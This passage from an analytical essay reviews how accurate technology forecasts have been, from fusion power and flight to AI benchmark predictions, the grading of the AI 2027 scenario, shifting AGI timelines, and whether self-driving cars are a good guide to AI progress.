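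### Technologies that came later than forecast, or not at all

Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that takes longer to arrive than forecast. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined that factories might be using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea before the end of the century. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

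In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that "our children" would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter" in their homes. He gave no date, and he mentioned it alongside an end to famine and much longer lives. People still disagree about whether he had ordinary nuclear reactors in mind or fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret. Those children are now old and their electricity is still metered, but his statement was a hope for the next generation, so it is a poor example of a missed deadline.

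Forecasts of crewed missions to Mars have named clearer dates and missed them. In 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed landing people there in 1982. Elon Musk said in 2011 that he could send someone in 10 years at best and 15 to 20 at worst, then in 2016 aimed to launch a crew in 2024, but nobody has gone. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, with a crewed expedition "in the works".

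Musk also set off enthusiasm for the hyperloop in 2013, when he published a design for passenger pods that would travel through tubes at nearly the speed of sound. Hyperloop One, one of the companies that took up the idea, aimed to have three systems in service by 2021. Two of its employees rode a pod along a short test track at about 100 miles per hour in 2020, and the company closed at the end of 2023.

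### Technologies that came sooner than forecast

In October 1903, after a flying machine crashed into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build one that worked. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. The newspaper was partly joking, but some people working on flight were pessimistic too. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

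In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from the transformation of atoms "moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a physicist who read a report of the speech, soon thought of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and a team in Chicago built the first reactor in 1942. Like Hubert Dreyfus on AI, Rutherford was right about the methods of the day but did not allow enough for new ones.

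Official experts can underestimate a technology even when they base their forecasts on calculations. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh about 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Forecasts of solar power were too pessimistic for a different reason. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow about tenfold to 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency describes such projections as scenarios based on government policies, which is a partial defence, but for years it kept projecting that growth would level off even as installations rose. The panels already worked in 2009, but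 the agency misjudged how fast they would become cheaper and how many people would buy them.

Brooks says he similarly failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 18 times in 2017 and more than 130 times in 2024. He is usually right that new technology spreads slowly, so this is evidence that even a careful sceptic can underestimate the growth of a product that already works.

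### Why famous failures give no base rate

Anyone could add cases to either list, but that would not show which kind of error is more common. Suppose that out of 1,000 forecasts, 600 are too early, 100 are too late and 300 are about right. Someone who remembers the ten most embarrassing errors of each kind will have two lists of ten, and would have the same if the figures for early and late forecasts were reversed.

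People remember broken promises by the rich or famous, and doubters who were soon proved wrong. They have little reason to remember the engineers who said in 2014 that the hyperloop would not be running by 2021. They also forget successful forecasts, because the results come to seem obvious. Few people now would be impressed that Kahn and Wiener expected businesses to use computers everywhere. Muehlhauser complained in an article for Open Philanthropy that most arguments he had seen about long-range forecasting were purely anecdotal.

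Forecasters also choose which of their own predictions to advertise. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to put on a website. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but the engineer's score of 7% comes from a list of predictions that one of those admirers cited as evidence. A sceptic who quotes only Musk's missed dates is also being selective.

### Field, distance and adoption

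The scored sets show three differences that are more useful than an overall average, and the clearest is between fields. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, while forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

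Albright's explanation is that the rising power and falling cost of computers were already visible as steady trends in 1967. John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that the trends of the 1960s were a bad guide to most other things. Anyone who projected the earlier pace of progress would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. This is Kay's general impression, and he did not score individual forecasts.

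This gives some support to AI forecasts that extend measured trends, since AI depends on computing. The advantage seems to come from having a steady trend to extend, because Simon and Good also made forecasts about computers but had no such trend. Even a correct trend can lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

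Forecasts that look further ahead also tend to be less accurate, though the evidence is mixed. In the Fye study, 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones, while Kott and Perconti's much longer forecasts scored 76% under a different test. Kurzweil's predictions allow a fairer comparison because he made one set for 2009 and another for 2019 in the same year, 1999. The predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, while those for 2019 were mostly false. Different volunteers rated the two sets, and only a few people rated the first, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Most short AI timelines fall within ten years, where forecasts did better, but more than 60% of the Fye study's forecasts in that range still failed.

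Forecasters have also been better at predicting what technology will be able to do than what people will do with it. Arb separated predictions about pure technical capability from those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. All three writers did better on the first kind:

| Writer | Technical capability, share right | Economy and culture, share right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% | 32% |
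| Clarke | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 41% | 19% |

Asimov made only 15 technical predictions that Arb could clearly mark as right or wrong, so his 73% is a rough figure. But the three writers together scored 51% on technical predictions and 35% on the rest. Kay noted that automated shops were technically feasible in 1998 but that people did not want them. Adoption can also go faster than expected, as it did with solar panels. So someone who correctly predicts when AI will be able to do a programmer's job could still be years too early or too late in predicting when companies will let it.

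## How forecasts of AI progress since 2016 have scored

Forecasters have recently predicted AI's test scores, its effects on jobs, revenue and public opinion, and when it will match humans at everything. They have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise, and they have erred in both directions about the wider effects. A few early dates for human-level AI have passed without it, but most of the dates now in dispute are in 2027 or later, so nobody can grade them yet.

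### Games and benchmarks

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Coulom had said he didn't like making predictions, and one person's guess is weak evidence of what the field expected.

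Most of the forecasts researchers have scored since 2016 concern benchmarks, fixed sets of problems used to compare AI models. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters to predict the best scores on four of them. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model could then solve about 7% of them, and the forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022, which Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called much faster progress than predicted. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the forecasters expected 57% and the best model got 68%. Both results fell far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters had also been overconfident. On a third benchmark, which tests whether a model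 can recognise images altered to fool it, progress was a little slower than they expected.

The accuracy of a forecast for a single date depends partly on luck. Google published its MATH result just before the deadline. If it had waited another week, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have looked too high. The forecast for 2025 is better evidence of a real error, because a model almost reached the predicted score three years early.

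A reader's comment under *AI Forecasting One Year In* suggests that the forecasters could have done better by looking at how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks after publication. On one language test, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, but two results are too few to establish that he is well calibrated.

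A much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as a mix of experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts gave an AI system about a 9% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had performed at gold-medal level. Across this question and three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and a reading test), the experts had given the actual outcomes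 an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

These four errors are not independent evidence, because language models improved faster after 2022 than most people expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to get all four questions wrong.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. At the start of that year, 421 people took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the results:

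| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

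Two of the forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents underestimated Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why the forecast for it was too high. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions.

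The respondents were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They were therefore much more optimistic about AI's abilities than the superforecasters of 2022. The later contest also looked only one year ahead, while the tournament looked three, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the forecasters and how much from the shorter forecasting period.

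Some well-informed forecasts for 2026 were again too low. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's January forecast of the year's longest 50% time horizon looked clearly too conservative by early March. Another January forecast extended the trend in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, from a top score of 154 to 169 by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September.

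The Forecasting Research Institute judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This judgment is provisional because some of the forecasts run to 2030. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the median. On the hardest problems in one programming benchmark, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

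### Bold predictions by named people

Most of the well-known forecasts that were too early came from individuals predicting what AI would replace or when it would surpass people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Even if AI had surpassed radiologists at reading scans on time, it would not have followed that hospitals should stop training them, since radiologists also do other work.

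Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Anthropic's later figures conflict. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool, as saying in January 2026 that AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of its code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%. The second figure is more specific, and it suggests that Anthropic, though closer to 90% than other companies, had still not quite reached it eight months after the six-month deadline.

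Even so, AI's share of the code written at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025. A sceptic who replied to Amodei that the figure would be 20% by the following May would have been off by at least 60 percentage points, while Amodei was off by no more than 20.

Elon Musk has also predicted several dates by which AI would surpass people. In 2020 he expected it to be vastly smarter than humans within five years. In 2024 he predicted that it would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent grading, marks that prediction as mostly false, though the grader adds that AI's abilities are so uneven that the claim is difficult to judge. In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. His date for AI thus slipped by about two years over five and a half years, far more slowly than his date for self-driving cars,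 so AI is getting closer by his own test of whether predictions come closer or recede.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton | AI reads scans better than radiologists, who should stop training | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Missed as a forecast about the profession |
| July 2020 | Musk | AI vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| March 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Mostly false |
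| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |
| January 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 or 2027 | Open |

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had advanced more slowly than he expected. He had less reason to exaggerate slow progress than fast progress, but he gave no number that could be checked.

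Some predictions missed their deadlines but came close to being right soon afterwards. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. If the proof is correct, AI helped solve a Millennium Prize problem about eleven months after McLau's deadline, though the model came from a different company.

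The *State of AI Report* grades its yearly predictions after twelve months, and it too attributes most of its misses to timing. Its *Predictions* page lists scores of 44% for hardware and 38% each for geopolitics and investment, with half credit for partial successes. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by 2019, but chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. Forecasts like these are much more useful for judging whether something will happen at all than whether it will happen in the next year.

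### Whether people who were right about benchmarks were right about effects

Respondents to the 2025 survey were good at predicting benchmarks but much worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

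By contrast, respondents overestimated the public's concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who gave much higher figures thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a major public issue in 2025.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. An event given a 30% chance can occur without the forecast being wrong, but their written reasons were more clearly wrong, since many doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people without expertise.

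Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also forecast AI revenue in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) judged that revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, because OpenAI was earning about $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $20 billion that spring. Anthropic was reportedly earning more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, and OpenAI about $70 billion in September, so their combined revenue had passed his figure, though neither company had reached it alone. The scorecard leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open.

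The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey mostly supports him, but revenue is an important exception. Companies were paying for AI much sooner than even a group of optimists had expected.

Revenue doesn't measure how much of a person's job AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. He doesn't dispute that the same forecasters understand benchmarks, and he calls many of their predictions "stunningly accurate", but he objects that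 benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

### How *AI 2027* scored for 2025

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, contains enough numbers for anyone to grade it. Eli Lifland, one of those colleagues, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives readers specific hypotheses, even if each is unlikely. He also said that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

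The AI Futures Project published its first results in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, it estimated a "pace of progress", the speed of real events relative to the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out, is a rough example. The scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. It took about six months, until October, so the valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

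| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Central run of the group's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of software research from AI | Already substantial in early 2025 | Reached that level only around the end of 2025 |
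| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Overall, the group estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the change would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved its estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

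The 65% depends on how the group took the average. It averaged first within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and the group thought that was too much weight for one subject. This was a sensible reason, and the method made the group's forecast look worse. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

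The figure for time horizons, 1.04, is more favorable to the forecast. It compares METR's measurements with a central run of the model the forecasting group used in April 2025. But the graph the group published contained an error that made the curve too steep, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. For readers who judged the forecast by the published graph, 0.66 is the right figure.

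The speed-up of software research is the hardest measure to grade because the AI Futures Project later revised its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomized trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had not known about this study and had set its estimate for early 2025 too high. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a site that had criticised the grading, one of the forecasters said this correction was the main reason for the measure's low score of 17%. AI had improved, but from a lower starting point than the forecasters had assumed.

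Better measurements have been slow to arrive. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues write that Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. By autumn, those with access to its best internal model claimed a speed-up of 12 times, The Indian Express reports. These estimates differ so much that someone could defend almost any grade by choosing among them.

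The group judged most of the scenario's verbal predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents would be able to order food but would struggle to attract users. It admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when it published the scenario. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 it thought the lead was two months at most.

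### The regrading in August and the surprise in November

In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. At that speed the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. It's unclear how much of the increase came from faster progress, because the group had also removed its older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, such as the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. Removing predictions whose dates have long passed is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it makes the new figure a poor guide to the forecast's whole record.

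Its biggest error by then was predicting that public attention to AI would rise, which had not happened in the survey the group was using. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had made the same mistake. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The group thought neither had happened. The scenario was roughly right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, since the gap was about four months by one measure.

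In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by an amount the scenario had projected for five months later. The forecast had looked too fast in February, but by the end of the year it looked too slow on its most important measure. The November comparison concerns one company and rests on largely redacted evidence, whereas the earlier grades covered many measures.

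Naam reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks his data on real tasks show that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated what AI can do. Both views could be partly right, because AI might speed up a company's research by doing many short tasks, well before it can manage a long project without supervision.

The group graded itself and could have favoured its own forecasts when deciding which predictions to keep, which average to report and what counted as "on pace", but it published the spreadsheet and reported several results that made it look bad. A more basic limitation is that all these grades concern the gradual early part of the scenario. The scenario's most controversial claim, that AI will take over AI research and then improve explosively during 2027, has not been tested, and progress at 65% or 90% of the predicted pace before then is little evidence of whether the explosion will occur.

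Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander praised it extravagantly in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and then listed some errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022, the export restrictions late in the year. Kokotajlo also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not occur. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and was not a neutral judge, but others can easily check these errors.

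### How expected dates have moved

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but changes in the forecasts offer some indirect evidence of their accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster will change her dates as she learns more, but she should not be able to predict the direction. If her date keeps moving in the same direction, as Musk's kept moving later for self-driving cars, she should have put it further in that direction to begin with.

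AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in a later one. Such large shifts toward earlier dates suggest that respondents to the earlier surveys underestimated AI's progress. The 2016 respondents also expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but language models could do so by around the end of 2022.

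These surveys are still a poor source of exact dates. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when they would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both should happen at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. That 69-year gap is far bigger than the change between any two surveys.

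On Metaculus, by contrast, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass several specific tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game, so some of the shift may reflect forecasters' doubt about when anyone will run those tests on one system.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when he began *AI 2027* and 2028 when he published it. In December 2025 the group's new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The dates moved earlier in April and August 2026, and again after METR found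 a large speed-up of that kind. These movements don't fit the pattern of a date that always stays the same distance away. But the group reversed its view on one important quantity within a year, so its dates need wide error margins.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, shows how a single input can determine a forecast. According to a later assessment by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power that money would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Her 30% figure came mainly from a paper about an old image-recognition task that had less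 room left for improvement. She had said this was the input she was least sure of.

### Whether any group has earned deference

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall in the 2022 tournament. The experts did better on the AI questions described above, but still gave what happened only about a 25% chance. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure small differences in skill. Someone who answered 38 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would usually get 13 to 25 right.

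So far, people with short timelines have forecast AI progress about as accurately as people with long ones. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about future benchmark scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI, as Lifland and Ege Erdil did. The disagreement is about what high scores mean, so more benchmark results won't resolve it.

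People who knew the field well were also surprised in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz thinks they should have believed what the companies were already saying. If METR's estimate is right, the companies were closer to the truth than careful outsiders this time, but trusting them in 2025 would have meant accepting Amodei's forecast about code, which was too early.

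An individual's record can also change quickly. Cotra's 2020 model underestimated algorithmic progress, yet she came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey. She was ranked on questions that resolved within a year, and someone can forecast those well without knowing when AI will be able to replace a scientist.

The median forecast of a well-informed group is a reasonable starting point for predicting benchmark scores a year ahead, with a wider margin above it than below. The same people have been wrong by factors of two or three about revenue, public opinion and the use of AI at work, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Only groups whose deadlines have passed have a record on human-level AI.

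## Whether driving is a good guide to other work done by AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have almost no track record, so sceptics cite the record of forecasts about self-driving cars. That record is a good guide only where the obstacles that delayed the cars also hold back AI that writes software, does research or runs an office. Some do, because rare failures matter in many kinds of work and customers everywhere take time to change their habits. But a car also has to react immediately, using a computer small enough to carry, and often cannot undo a mistake, whereas most office work has none of these constraints.

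### Driving as a lower bound on human-level AI

Brooks published the boldest version of the analogy in 2019. He argued that an AI with general human abilities ought to be able to drive a car, so self-driving cars set a lower bound on when human-level AI will arrive, and he believes it is "a very low bound". By this reasoning, if cars that can drive anywhere are 30 to 50 years away, human-level AI must be at least as far off. Replying to a reader, he put the argument in terms of sets, with general intelligence including everything that driving requires and much more. In a survey of experts he had guessed that AGI would arrive in 2200, and he later changed this to 2300.

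*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) goes further and calls self-driving "child's play" compared with AGI. Insects and baby animals can cross unfamiliar ground without bumping into things, and people have trained rats and goldfish to steer small vehicles. The essay lists 31 predictions about self-driving cars made between 1940 and 2023 and grades 27 of them as too optimistic, though Elon Musk made eight of the 31. If engineers have struggled this long with something a goldfish can learn, they presumably have much further to go before a machine can do everything a person can.

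The set argument is valid if human-level AI has to include every physical skill, but most of the disputed forecasts are narrower. An automated coder only has to write software, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. An AI might meet either description and still be unable to drive, as some excellent scientists are.

Even on the broad definition, the argument establishes the order of events but not their dates. If researchers build a general AI in 2035, it will be able to drive, so cars that can go anywhere will also become possible in 2035. Chris Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years for such cars rules this out only if we assume that no general AI will arrive first. In any case, he was talking about how long the cars would take to spread.

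The goldfish are even weaker evidence. They show that animals evolved the ability to move around, which took hundreds of millions of years, but a goldfish would not be safe driving on a public road. The main difficulty for engineers was going hundreds of thousands of miles without a crash, rather than steering.

### Demonstrations and the "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, bases his version of the analogy on reliability. He told Patel in October 2025 that a Waymo had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that he had thought the technology was very close. He now describes the years that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. During his five years at Tesla, the team added two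 or three nines.

On this view, a good demonstration shows only that a system has its first nine, and the time remaining depends on how many more the job needs. Human drivers have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles, which is between five and six nines per mile. A car that already had one nine per mile would need almost five more to match them, which would take roughly eight to twelve years at Tesla's rate of 20 to 30 months each. Karpathy did not say what his nines measured, so the match with the actual delay may be partly luck. But his account explains, without blaming hype, how an engineer could see a perfect drive in 2014 and still be a decade away from a product.

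The journalist Timothy B. Lee was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. He began covering them more closely in 2017 because he thought they were about to become a large business, and Waymo's minivan order the next year excited him. His comparison of the AI industry in January 2025 with the self-driving industry in 2018 is mainly about mood, which makes it weaker evidence than Karpathy's because the mood did not cause the delay. The comparison is also a reason to avoid too much pessimism. Lee (2018), in *The hype around driverless cars came crashing down in 2018*, described a model from the consulting firm Gartner in which people first expect too much of a new technology and then too little. Anyone who gave up on driverless cars in December 2018 did so less than two years before Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public.

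### Moravec's paradox

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) opens with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020 and traces overconfidence about AI to four mistakes. People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. They name programs and tests after human abilities, such as reading comprehension, and then take a high score as proof of the ability. They assume that intelligence doesn't need a body. And they assume that whatever is easy for a person will be easy for a machine, though some of these things are very hard for machines.

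The last mistake comes from ignoring Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People see and move so well that they don't notice how hard seeing and moving are.

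Mitchell's point helps explain why the cars were late, but it also undermines the claim that driving is a low bound. If driving uses abilities that evolution has long refined and mathematics uses recent ones, machines might well master mathematics first. Paul Christiano drew this conclusion after losing his bets on robotaxis. He thinks driving could easily be as hard for a machine as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder, and he notes that this view was common long before 2016, so nobody invented it to excuse the delay. Later events fit the paradox. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, when no car could yet drive itself on every road.

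A sceptic can answer with Moravec's own explanation that reasoning works only because a much older and mostly unconscious kind of knowledge supports it. A scientist deciding which experiment is worth a year of work, or an engineer who senses that a design will cause trouble, may depend on such knowledge as much as a driver does. Mitchell expected common sense to remain the great obstacle. She was too pessimistic about at least one part of it, because she listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and chatbots were conversing fluently by the end of 2022. The paradox is therefore a poor reason to expect all intellectual work to be easier for AI than driving. It suggests only that AI will handle the parts people can spell out before the parts they do without knowing how, and most professional jobs contain both.

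### Work that people can check and correct

Christiano also objects that driving is an unusual job even for humans. Most of it is easy, but drivers must not fail in the rare dangerous moments. Programmers, by contrast, can test and revise their code before anyone uses it. He adds that in many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as chances to do something valuable than as chances to do harm. He expects the gap between "pretty good" and good enough to appear throughout machine learning, but thinks that expecting it to delay software as long as it delayed cars relies too heavily on one example.

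Checking can make an AI's work much more reliable. Suppose an AI gets one piece of work in ten wrong, tests catch 90% of the errors, and the AI redoes whatever fails until it passes. About one in 90 of the pieces it delivers will then be wrong. A second, independent check that is equally good reduces this to about one in 900. Each check cuts the error rate roughly tenfold without any improvement in the AI. The benefit shrinks if the checks share the AI's blind spots, as they may when the same model writes both the code and the tests. A self-driving car cannot work this way at a junction, because it cannot retry a turn that went badly.

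Errors accumulate over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Long office tasks therefore require very high reliability at each step, as driving does, unless someone or something catches the errors along the way.

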